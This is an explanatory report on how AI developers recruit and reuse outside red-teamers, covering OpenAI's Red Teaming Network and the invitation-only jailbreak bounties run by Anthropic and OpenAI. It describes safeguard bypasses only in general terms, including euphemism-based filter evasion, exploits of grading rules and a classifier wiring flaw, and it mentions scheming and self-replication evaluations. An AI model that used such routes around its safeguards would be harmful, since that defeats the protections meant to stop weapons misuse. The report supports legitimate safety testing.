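# Developer-Run External Red-Teaming Networks for Frontier AI Models

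## What is a developer-run red-teaming network?

A developer-run red-teaming network is a list of outside people whom an AI company has already vetted and can repeatedly ask to look for failures and dangerous abilities in its models. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which opened to applicants in September 2023. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also use outside testers, but recruit them in other ways, such as through bounties open only to selected people or contracts with experts and specialist organisations.

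### What the testers do

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or reveal dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates realistic attacks to find a system's weak points and learn what an adversary could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, applies the idea to AI in *What is Red Teaming?*, which describes it as a structured way to probe for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The usual target is a frontier model, a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

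Probing a model includes more than attacking it. OpenAI said in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, that red teaming also covers innocent inputs that lead to harmful results. One of its examples was testing the image-reading version of GPT-4 for people with low vision, where the worry is presumably a wrong description that the user has no way to check.

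OpenAI has since used the term "red teaming" more narrowly. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress-testing particular safeguards. It uses "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and report in a survey how much it helped. A biologist checking whether a model could plan a lab experiment was therefore red teaming in 2024, but doing subject-matter expert probing by the end of 2025, so counts of "red teamers" from different years may not be comparable.

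Red-teamers can be a company's own employees. When Microsoft got access to GPT-4 in late 2022, it had more than 20 of its own specialists in law, policy, security and other fields test the raw model, and later had more than 50 test Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use it. Those were internal red teams, although Microsoft also consulted a few national security experts. OpenAI uses internal red teaming, external red teaming, which brings in people from outside the company, and automated red teaming, in which one AI model writes attacks on another.

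A red-teaming effort with a defined scope is a campaign, and the people who take part are its cohort. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI runs one. Staff first decide what they want to learn about the model and choose a suitable cohort. They also decide which version or versions of the model the cohort will test, and provide an interface, instructions and a format for reporting results, typically the prompt, the model's output and a risk rating. Afterwards they check the findings against company policy, change the policy if it has a gap, and turn the useful examples into automated tests they can rerun on later models. For the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) converted thousands of its testers' adversarial conversations into automated tests, which measured how often the system let forbidden images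 through and how often it refused acceptable requests.

Which version the testers see largely decides what they can learn. Developers save a model at various points in its training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. An early checkpoint may lack most of its safeguards, the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to prevent harmful use. In a finished product these can be several layers deep. The system card for a recent image generator, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes classifiers that screen the text of a request, others that screen any image the user supplies, and a last check on the finished picture before the user sees it. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its testing and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card.)

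When a model refuses a request, the tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about what it knows. So developers sometimes give testers a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave one to a panel of experts, who tried their own biological scenarios for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and then scored how much the model would help a novice.

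A less finished model is not always better for testing, though. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* notes that expert testers found the base model, trained only to predict text, hard to use effectively, so the card focuses on an early version trained to follow instructions and on the released version. Ahmad and colleagues add that findings from an early version can be obsolete by launch.

### What makes a pool "standing"

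OpenAI's network is a standing pool, which three features set apart: the developer selects members before it has a particular test in mind, can call on them repeatedly without a new search, and decides who works on each project. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI offered the network as an alternative to one-off selection before major launches, described the members as a "bench" of experts, and reserved the choice of whom to contact for each project. Other ways of getting outsiders to test a model share some of these features.

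| Arrangement | Who selects the testers, and when? | Can the developer call the same people again? | Who decides who takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pool | The developer, before any particular test | Yes, without a new search | The developer |
| One-off expert recruitment | The developer, for one launch | Only by approaching them afresh | The developer |
| Paid crowd work through a vendor | The vendor, from its own workforce | It can order more work, perhaps from different people | Usually the vendor |
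| Open bounty | Nobody: anyone who accepts the rules can enter | No: testers come when they like | The testers themselves |
| Third-party assessor | The assessor, from its own staff | It can engage the organisation again | The assessor, once the developer has picked the organisation |
| Government testing institute | The government | Only as far as their agreement goes | The institute |

OpenAI makes much the same distinctions. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Red Teaming Network as part of OpenAI's testing, and deals separately with independent labs such as METR and Apollo, the US and UK government institutes, and a public bug bounty. The difference is clearest with a government institute. The US institute, CAISI, used its own team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, with early access from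 OpenAI.

Some campaigns fit more than one row of the table. The red teamers for the GPT-4o image generator came partly from the Red Teaming Network and partly from Scale AI, a vendor. A bounty becomes more like a pool when entry is by invitation and the same people return.

Third-party assessment can also be hard to distinguish from a red-teaming network. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three jobs that assessors can do for a developer: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by methods the assessor chooses, and supplying expertise or extra staff when the developer runs short. An organisation doing the third job keeps its own name and staff, but its work is close to a pool member's. OpenAI's panels of subject-matter experts are even harder to classify. OpenAI counts them as third-party assessment, but they consist of people it invited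 to try its model and fill in its survey. By the three features above, such a panel is one-off recruitment, or use of a standing pool if its members already belonged to one.

Some schemes take applications, as OpenAI's network did, but work differently. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to examine the company's next frontier models. Applicants sought access to a model for evaluations and demonstrations they would propose themselves, whereas network members wait for the developer to call on them. OpenAI said that the scheme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming.

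### How the practice arose

Early outside scrutiny of OpenAI's models was not very systematic. The company made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3, its 2020 text generator, but scholars were still testing the model for bias while commercial customers were using it. When a journalist asked about this in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team, later one of the white paper's authors, acknowledged the overlap and said that perhaps this should change.

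According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red team DALL·E 2, an image generator, in February 2022, before its release. One of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users in at first. OpenAI took the advice. The first users were about 400 employees, board members, academics and artists, and commercial use was not allowed. The preview began in April, but OpenAI soon moved to widen access. In its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), dated 18 May, it said it would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list.

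OpenAI made a larger one-off effort to recruit outside experts for GPT-4, starting in August 2022, the month the model finished training. It approached researchers and professionals in a dozen or so fields, from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The experts first tested the areas where OpenAI guessed the risks were highest, and OpenAI then adjusted and repeated the process as it added new safeguards. In a separate third-party evaluation, the Alignment Research Center examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

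OpenAI said it had chosen people for their research or experience in the risk areas, which favoured those with advanced degrees or industry careers, and that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought these backgrounds had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also said that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already have in mind. This is a weakness because the exercise is partly meant to find risks nobody has thought of.

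In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent domain experts for every major public release within scope. This covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available. Testers were to give particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. The companies also promised bounties or contests for people who report weaknesses, and public reports that would include the results of adversarial testing.

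Most of the companies already ran internal red teams, but KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that all of them had now committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. The Associated Press pointed out the same day, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the commitment didn't settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The text also didn't specify who would pick the independent experts, which left that choice to the companies.

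### Why OpenAI wanted a network

OpenAI announced its network about two months after the promise to cover every major release. It said it wanted outside input to be more continuous and more diverse than recruiting before each big launch allowed. It planned to call on members at various stages of a model's or product's development, and to let them compare notes between campaigns. The promise may also have played a part, since covering every major release means finding experts regularly rather than occasionally.

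The main argument for a standing list is timing. In its submission to the standards agency, OpenAI said it tries to bring in red teamers as early as is reasonable, because early findings can still affect the safeguards and the decision to release. A company that starts looking for a virologist shortly before launch has missed that chance, whereas one with a standing list has already found and vetted its experts. A list can also cover a wider range of people than any one cohort. That should help with the narrowness OpenAI admitted to over GPT-4, provided that the company calls the less obvious people on the list.

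Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for using outside testers. The first is to discover new risks, especially when a model gains an ability that no existing test covers. For instance, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice. The second is to stress-test safeguards by looking for ways around them, as when testers of DALL·E got past the filter on sexual images by using innocuous words for things that look similar. The third is to bring in knowledge that the company lacks, such as knowledge of regional politics, medicine or laboratory safety. The fourth is independent assessment, in which outside experts help judge the risks. OpenAI believes this makes the results more trustworthy because it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

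OpenAI told the standards agency that red teaming alone cannot show how likely a model is to do harm, or how severe the harm would be, because it covers many kinds of risk thinly. Red teaming can find a problem and supply the first examples for a test that measures it.

For the first three purposes, letting the developer choose the testers does little harm and may even help. OpenAI knows what its new model can do and where its safeguards are weak, so it is well placed to judge when it needs a chemist or a Swahili speaker. How a tester was chosen also doesn't affect whether a flaw they find is real. Independent assessment is different because the value of the testers' opinion depends partly on how they were chosen, and in a standing pool the company whose model is being tested chooses them. OpenAI's account has shifted on this point. In November 2025 it described red teaming as a way to stress-test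 safeguards and gather data for building evaluations, and it used "independent evaluations" for work by outside organisations that apply their own methods.

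## How did OpenAI recruit and select members of its Red Teaming Network?

OpenAI posted an open call for the network on its website on 19 September 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and there is no public record of a second round.

### The open call

OpenAI invited domain experts from anywhere in the world to apply. It said it also wanted to work with research institutions and civil society organisations, but did not explain how organisations would join or whether they would send their own staff. Applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI told them it most valued their willingness to engage and bring their own perspective.

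OpenAI also defined "expert" fairly loosely. In its 2024 submission to the US standards agency, the company said the term covers expertise from lived experience as well as from knowledge of a field, so someone who had spent years helping victims of online abuse could presumably apply without an academic post.

OpenAI listed 26 domains in its call, about twice as many as it had covered in recruiting for GPT-4, and welcomed expertise in others. Many were academic subjects such as chemistry, economics, anthropology and law. Others were areas where AI might do harm, including child safety, disinformation, biometrics and political use. A few came from AI safety research, including alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking content, which AI systems might do to communicate unnoticed).

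OpenAI selected members on a rolling basis. After the application deadline, it said it aimed to tell applicants the result by the end of the year.

The call listed seven things that OpenAI was looking for:

- knowledge or experience of a field that matters for red teaming
- a passion for making AI safer
- no conflicts of interest
- varied backgrounds, including people from groups that are usually underrepresented
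- a spread of members across different parts of the world
- a good command of at least two languages
- technical skill, though applicants could do without it

OpenAI called these "some criteria", so there may have been more. When it repeated the list to the standards agency, it described technical ability as "helpful but not required", which suggests that applicants with technical ability had a slight edge over otherwise similar ones.

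The items on background, geography and language look like a response to the GPT-4 exercise, since OpenAI had admitted that most of its testers for that exercise had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI also said in the call that it was prioritizing geographic diversity and a range of domains.

Membership was a much looser commitment than a job. OpenAI promised to pay members for time spent on projects, but not for membership itself, and it published no rate. Members could share observations with each other between campaigns, continue publishing their own research, and pursue other opportunities.

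Members accepted that nondisclosure agreements would cover their project work, which might stay confidential indefinitely. They were not guaranteed work, and OpenAI told applicants that even five hours in a year would be useful.

### What the criteria leave open

OpenAI did not publish weights for its criteria. It said technical ability was optional, but not which of the other criteria an applicant had to meet. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have turned away an outstanding chemist for speaking only one language, but the call doesn't rule it out.

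Geographic diversity raises a different difficulty because it is a property of the group, not of any single applicant. Whether a chemist from Nairobi makes the network more diverse depends on who is already in it. With rolling selection, it could also depend on when she applied. The list was nearly empty in September, but an equally good applicant in late November might have found several similar people already on it.

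The most important gap is that OpenAI did not define conflicts of interest. A tester with money in a rival company might exaggerate a model's flaws or use what they learn to help the rival, which would mainly harm OpenAI. A tester who owns shares in OpenAI, sells a product built on its models or hopes for more paid testing might play down a serious flaw, putting the public at risk. A company screening its own testers has more reason to look for the first kind of conflict than the second.

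The call also didn't explain whether applicants had to declare their interests, who would check them, or whether a declared interest would exclude someone from the whole network or only from certain projects. OpenAI can't have meant that every outside interest would disqualify an applicant, since it told members they were free to pursue other opportunities.

OpenAI has since been more explicit about conflicts of interest with a different group of outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. Unlike the 2023 call, the pilot's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably intervals that must pass before or after an assessor does other work that could affect their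 judgement.

Suppose two hypothetical people apply in October 2023. The first is a virologist in Brazil who speaks Portuguese and English and has never used a language model. The second is an engineer in San Francisco who has spent ten years finding ways to fool AI systems and owns shares in an OpenAI competitor.

The virologist's case is fairly easy. Biology is on the list of domains, her inexperience with AI doesn't count against her, and her location and languages are in her favour. She still has to show a passion for AI safety, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the call how someone new to the field would do that. She might also have a conflict of interest. If she has a grant to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons, she would gain professionally from finding that it could, and OpenAI doesn't say in the call whether that counts as a conflict.

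The engineer has the expertise, and also the technical ability that OpenAI regarded as a bonus, but he owns shares in a rival. If "no conflicts of interest" is a strict requirement and such shares count as a conflict, OpenAI has to reject him. Otherwise, it could treat the shares as one consideration among several, ask him to sell them, or admit him and keep him away from unreleased models. The last option would be practical because OpenAI said in its call that some members might test models already on the market. The published criteria allow all of these outcomes, and they also allow OpenAI to turn down the virologist because it already has enough biologists.

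OpenAI has not published the number of applicants, the acceptance rate or its vetting procedure, so it is hard to tell how it applied the criteria or how much weight to give its description of the members as "trusted and experienced experts". If, hypothetically, it accepted 150 of 200 applicants, the network was mostly a sign-up list, but if it accepted 150 of 10,000, it was highly selective.

Public accounts by network members are scarce, and none describes applying or being chosen. The closest is *OpenAI*, a case study by the security consultancy ControlPlane about its employee Torin van den Bulk, who tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, the web-browsing agent Operator and the research assistant Deep Research. ControlPlane links his role to OpenAI's page about the network. It says he began with live access to checkpoints, and that the testing changed as OpenAI adapted its safeguards to what testers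 found. The case study is mostly about results, many taken from OpenAI's system cards, and doesn't cover how he joined, what he earned or how OpenAI checked him for conflicts of interest.

Nondisclosure agreements may be part of the reason for the silence. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of red-teamers, compares their work with other jobs that make similar emotional demands. It identifies a lack of open discussion as a common problem across these professions and suggests nondisclosure agreements as a possible cause. It warns that people who can't talk about distressing work find it harder to cope with. This silence also makes it harder for outsiders to learn how OpenAI selects members.

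### Picking early winners

Selected testers get early access to a model, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business, as red-teamers often have research interests or other stakes outside their testing role. Ahmad and colleagues call this problem "picking early winners".

A tester can benefit in this way without leaking anything. For example, a researcher who spends a month with an unreleased model that understands speech much better than earlier ones would know its strengths and weaknesses by launch day, when others in her field are just starting to use it. She would also have thought of experiments to run on the public version. A start-up founder might have used the month to work out which product the new model makes possible.

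Screening applicants for conflicts of interest can't prevent this, because the advantage comes from the access itself. The virologist might join with no stake in AI and acquire one during her first project. A standing pool could make the problem worse, because the same people may get a head start at one launch after another. But if the developer calls on different members each time, it could also spread the benefit more widely than one-off recruitment does.

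ControlPlane's case study shows a milder form of the advantage. The consultancy presents its employee's work for OpenAI as evidence of its skill, and ends by inviting readers to ask about its AI security services. This isn't improper, and the experience probably makes those services better, but a competitor whose staff OpenAI did not choose can't advertise the same thing. The case study also suggests that selling AI security services was not, by itself, a disqualifying conflict of interest.

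Ahmad and colleagues say the problem needs addressing but don't propose a remedy. They do suggest remedies for some other risks on the same list. For example, they suggest mental health support for testers who have to deal with disturbing material.

OpenAI's agreements with outside organisations that assess models before release offer a partial remedy. Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 forbid assessors from using confidential information, "commercially or otherwise", for anything except their work for OpenAI. Assessors may use their results in research only if the use is non-commercial and OpenAI approves. Network members may have signed something similar, but their agreements are not public. A strict contract can stop a start-up founder from copying a confidential document, but it would be very hard to prove that she chose her next product because of something she noticed while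 testing.

Aviv Ovadya, who red teamed GPT-4 before the network existed, argued that finding harms does not fix them. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *How About a Break?*, he urged companies like OpenAI to also offer early access and resources for "defense and resilience". For instance, if a new model makes it easier to write convincing scam messages, a bank would benefit from having it a month before scammers do.

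I think these two positions are compatible, because the fairness worry is about private gain and Ovadya's proposal is about protecting the public. But private gain and public protection are hard to separate in practice. A security firm that gets a model early can protect its clients sooner and also win clients from firms that had to wait.

### The early-access program

In December 2024, a month after the white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models so they could study them before release. The invitation was part of a series of announcements called "12 Days of OpenAI". OpenAI described the program as a complement to its existing testing, which it said included the Red Teaming Network, so this was not a second round of recruitment for the network.

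Researchers could propose two main kinds of project. One was to build evaluations, or repeatable tests, for capabilities that might have serious consequences for safety or security. The other was to create controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, could cause significant harm without further protections. OpenAI encouraged applicants to focus on capabilities that widely used models lacked, so that the demonstrations would reveal new risks.

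It gave three existing projects as examples of what it wanted. The first compared AI agents with human experts at AI research and development. The second tested models for scheming, which roughly means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what their developers or users want. The third was AgentHarm, a benchmark for how harmful AI agents can be.

All three are research projects that can make a scholar's reputation, so the program deliberately offered something close to the research advantage that the white paper had warned about. An open application makes this fairer because any qualified researcher could apply, although those selected would still have the advantage of seeing the models before everyone else. But their work could give the public an earlier and better understanding of the risks, which is a good reason to accept some unfairness.

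### What has happened to the network since?

OpenAI still presented the network as an important part of its testing in 2025. In February, ahead of an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the network as "extensive". According to the update, its members included research institutions, civil society organisations and individual experts, and helped identify cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats as well as harms to society.

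OpenAI described the network again on 15 April 2025 in its submission to the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which the OECD publishes AI developers' accounts of how they manage risk. Asked how it tests models before they leave development, OpenAI answered that its red teaming draws on the network's "trusted and experienced experts" in a wide variety of domains. It did not say how many members the network had or how it vetted them, and it referred readers to the 2023 announcement for details. It cited GPT-4o, which had more than 100 external testers, as an example of its red teaming, but did not say how many of those testers were network members.

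Later descriptions of OpenAI's outside testing are less specific. The November 2025 post with the contract excerpts mentions "structured red teaming efforts" with external experts but not the network. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says only that OpenAI "may solicit" input from external experts. This leaves OpenAI free to use the network, other experts, or none.

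OpenAI has not reopened applications on the network's web page. After the 2023 deadline, it posted a notice that it might hold further rounds "in the near future". In November 2026 the page no longer included that remark, but still stated that applications for "this phase" had closed on 1 December 2023.

OpenAI has opened other routes for outsiders in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $25,000 for getting past the model's biological safeguards. It invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", which may overlap with the network, and also considered new applicants. Also in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that funds independent research by external researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Neither scheme is a new round of recruitment for the network.

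OpenAI has not announced an end to the network and may still be calling on the people it selected in 2023. It reported in September 2026 that it had continued external red teaming for GPT-6 Astra.

If OpenAI still relies mainly on that first intake, though, the list is probably out of date. OpenAI told the standards agency in 2024 that the best mix of testers would change as models gained new abilities. Ahmad and colleagues add that, as models improve, people need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. The areas they list for testing include AI research and development and a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Neither was a domain in the 2023 call, although computer science and alignment are close. OpenAI could have filled such gaps by approaching people privately. If so, the newer members may have joined under criteria that it has never published.

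## How do invitation-only bounties choose and reuse testers?

An invitation-only bounty pays selected testers for finding a specified kind of failure. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such bounties, and both have started carrying testers over from one model to the next, so each has a kind of standing pool of testers.

Both companies use a similar process. Researchers apply, or the developer invites them. Those who pass vetting join a private platform and attack one system under rules that define what counts as success. When the developer has something new to test, it can move them to that without asking them to reapply. OpenAI promised to pay members of its Red Teaming Network for their time, but bounty testers generally earn money only if they succeed.

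### Why the target is a universal jailbreak

Companies used to be reluctant to pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. In August 2024 Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that many developers' bounties excluded jailbreaks. He added that people broadly recognised that every deployed model was jailbreakable "to some extent". A company that paid for every jailbreak would therefore mostly get reports of a weakness it already knew about.

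Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their largest rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model past its safeguards across many harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic worries most about this kind. Somebody with no scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question in ten wouldn't help them much.

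Even a fairly good jailbreak might not get an attacker through a long process. If the process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting what they need at each, they will complete all ten only about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a rough model like this to argue that imperfect safeguards can still greatly reduce the danger, though they stress that it is only illustrative. The model overstates the protection by treating the steps as independent, because a jailbreak that gets past a filter on one question will often get past it on the next.

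To run a contest for universal jailbreaks, the developer writes a short list of harmful questions and counts how many of them a single jailbreak gets the model to answer. The developer has to decide how detailed an answer must be and how many answers make a jailbreak universal, and both choices affect the result a good deal.

### How Anthropic chose its first large cohort

Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its public models with HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for other firms. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, announced that the bounty would also cover unreleased safeguards, with a top reward of $15,000. Anthropic asked for experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks, and said that starting with invited testers would let it give them timely feedback.

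The safeguards were Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. The tested version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic has published much more about how it chose these testers than OpenAI has about its network. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, six of whom it found by other routes. The form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Anthropic then had one of its own models, Claude 3 Opus, grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. (An applicant who was really good at jailbreaking could, in principle, have started with the grader.)

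Anthropic accepted about half of applicants, which is not very selective, and it did not require a track record. Most of the people it invited had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters, but the group also included university professors and what Sharma and colleagues call "motivated newcomers".

Only about 183 of the 405 admitted testers were active. Sharma and colleagues counted testers as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

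### What the first cohort achieved

The testers tried to get the model to answer ten questions. Anthropic told them how the defences were built, and for most of the program it let them revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. To pass, an answer had to contain at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a helpful-only model. Payment rose with the number of questions answered.

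Testers sent in 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues analysed 85 after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a later version. No report contained answers to all ten questions at the half-detail standard, but nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six even with all their reports combined.

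Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That is correct by the standard in the paper's abstract, which requires a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's on most of the questions. If half that detail were enough, nine reports would qualify.

Sharma and colleagues reasonably reply that the half-detail scores overstated the attackers' success. When they read the high-scoring answers themselves, they found that many contained no usable instructions. They concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system and that testers had targeted it instead of the classifiers. Bounties in general carry this risk, because testers who are paid by score will work to satisfy the scoring rules.

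One reported attack at first seemed to beat every defense. The classifier had worked and flagged the text, but a fault in how Anthropic had connected it to the model let a little of the text through afterward. The discovery was still useful, because a real attacker could have exploited the fault too.

The "thousands of hours" of red teaming in the paper's title is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues based it on usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Their average estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester. They warn that people may have overstated their hours.

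Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completing the survey. This comes to about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for specialist work. There were only 85 valid reports, so at least 98 of the 183 active testers had none, and the money can't have been spread evenly. A bounty like this gets a lot of work for little money, but it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

Anthropic also could not have sold the system they attacked, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic later built versions that refused far less, but in this paper it tested those with automated attacks instead of a new round of human testers.

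### From one round to a continuing pool

The bounty became something like a standing pool of testers in May 2025, when Anthropic (2025) began a new round with researchers from the previous year's program and also took new applications. Testers tried to find universal jailbreaks in an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers, this time protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top reward rose to $25,000. Anthropic wanted to know whether the safeguards were ready for its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it expected some future models to need.

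The round ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic announced that the participants would move to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, which would also cover "other safety systems we may develop". This let the company reuse its vetted testers on future systems. Anthropic also kept accepting applications, which OpenAI had stopped doing for its network in 2023.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four successive designs. The first was probably the one tested in the May 2025 round, since it protected the model used in that round. Testers now had eight questions, and the paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

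| Safeguards | Model protected | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
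| A check on the model's internal activity, backed by a filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Bounty testers eventually found four universal jailbreaks against the first design and one against the second. Those against the first design took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates, and the one against the second took 100 hours.

The rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell from 0.0187 per thousand queries for the first design to 0.005 for the last, but the last figure comes from a single jailbreak in 198,000 queries. If the final design had been no better than the one before it, testers would have found only one or two on average in that many queries. The evidence that the last step improved security is therefore weak, although that step clearly made the safeguards cheaper to run.

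Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two designs. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers, and shifted money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their marking schemes, as practice. Most of these changes should have made the testers more effective, so the lack of a universal jailbreak against the later designs is somewhat more reassuring. However, paying less for narrow attacks could have reduced the number of high-risk ones reported, because a tester with six answers out of eight had less reason to submit them.

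According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, against which bounty testers had found none, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. It isn't clear whether they succeeded because they were more skilled, had better tools or kept going for longer. Whatever the reason, a bounty that ends without a winner shows only that its own testers didn't find a qualifying jailbreak in the time allowed and for the reward offered.

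Free access to a model can also attract people who want it for something other than red teaming. To exclude people who may not have been red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Anthropic later replaced testers' general credits with access to one designated model, partly to prevent misuse, which suggests that vetting had not been enough.

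### Anthropic's programs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic added a HackerOne program through which security researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. The program followed a dispute about how serious one jailbreak was. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June as the controls ended, argued that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The same post announced the HackerOne program and did not mention an invitation requirement.

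Anthropic also drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four components are universality, or breadth, how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how easily an attacker could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Anthropic explained in July that a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. The scale grades universality by degree, whereas the bounties needed a cut-off to decide whom to pay.

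Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that expert researchers were still looking. It is less clear whether the older bounty on chemical and biological jailbreaks was still admitting new testers at that time.

Anthropic has a separate bounty, also hosted by HackerOne, that pays for security holes in its code and infrastructure, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. In May 2026 Anthropic closed another channel for reporting vulnerabilities and directed everyone to this bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty's policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model, which researchers can report by email instead. Even a serious jailbreak, such as one that gets Claude to describe a weapon, therefore doesn't qualify for a reward from this bounty.

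### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI took up the same idea in 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on 17 July, asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar challenge for GPT-5 in September. Both invited applications from people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

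The rules were stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. The prompt had to work from a new conversation and get the model to answer every question without triggering OpenAI's moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the first person to do this would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial success, but a tester who found a second universal jailbreak later was not guaranteed any payment.

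OpenAI had already released both models when it announced these bounties. This largely avoids the problem of "picking early winners", since the testers were attacking models that anyone could use. Anthropic's May 2025 round nearly avoided it too, because the model was public and only the safeguards were new. The drawback for OpenAI is that a jailbreak found after release may already be in use by someone who didn't apply for the bounty.

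In April 2026, OpenAI narrowed the task for GPT-5.5. Testers had to attack the model in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool, and answer five questions instead of ten. Anyone who missed the first cohort could still be accepted into a later one without reapplying. OpenAI also directly invited a list of trusted biology testers but did not explain how it had compiled the list. Some of them may have come from its earlier bounties.

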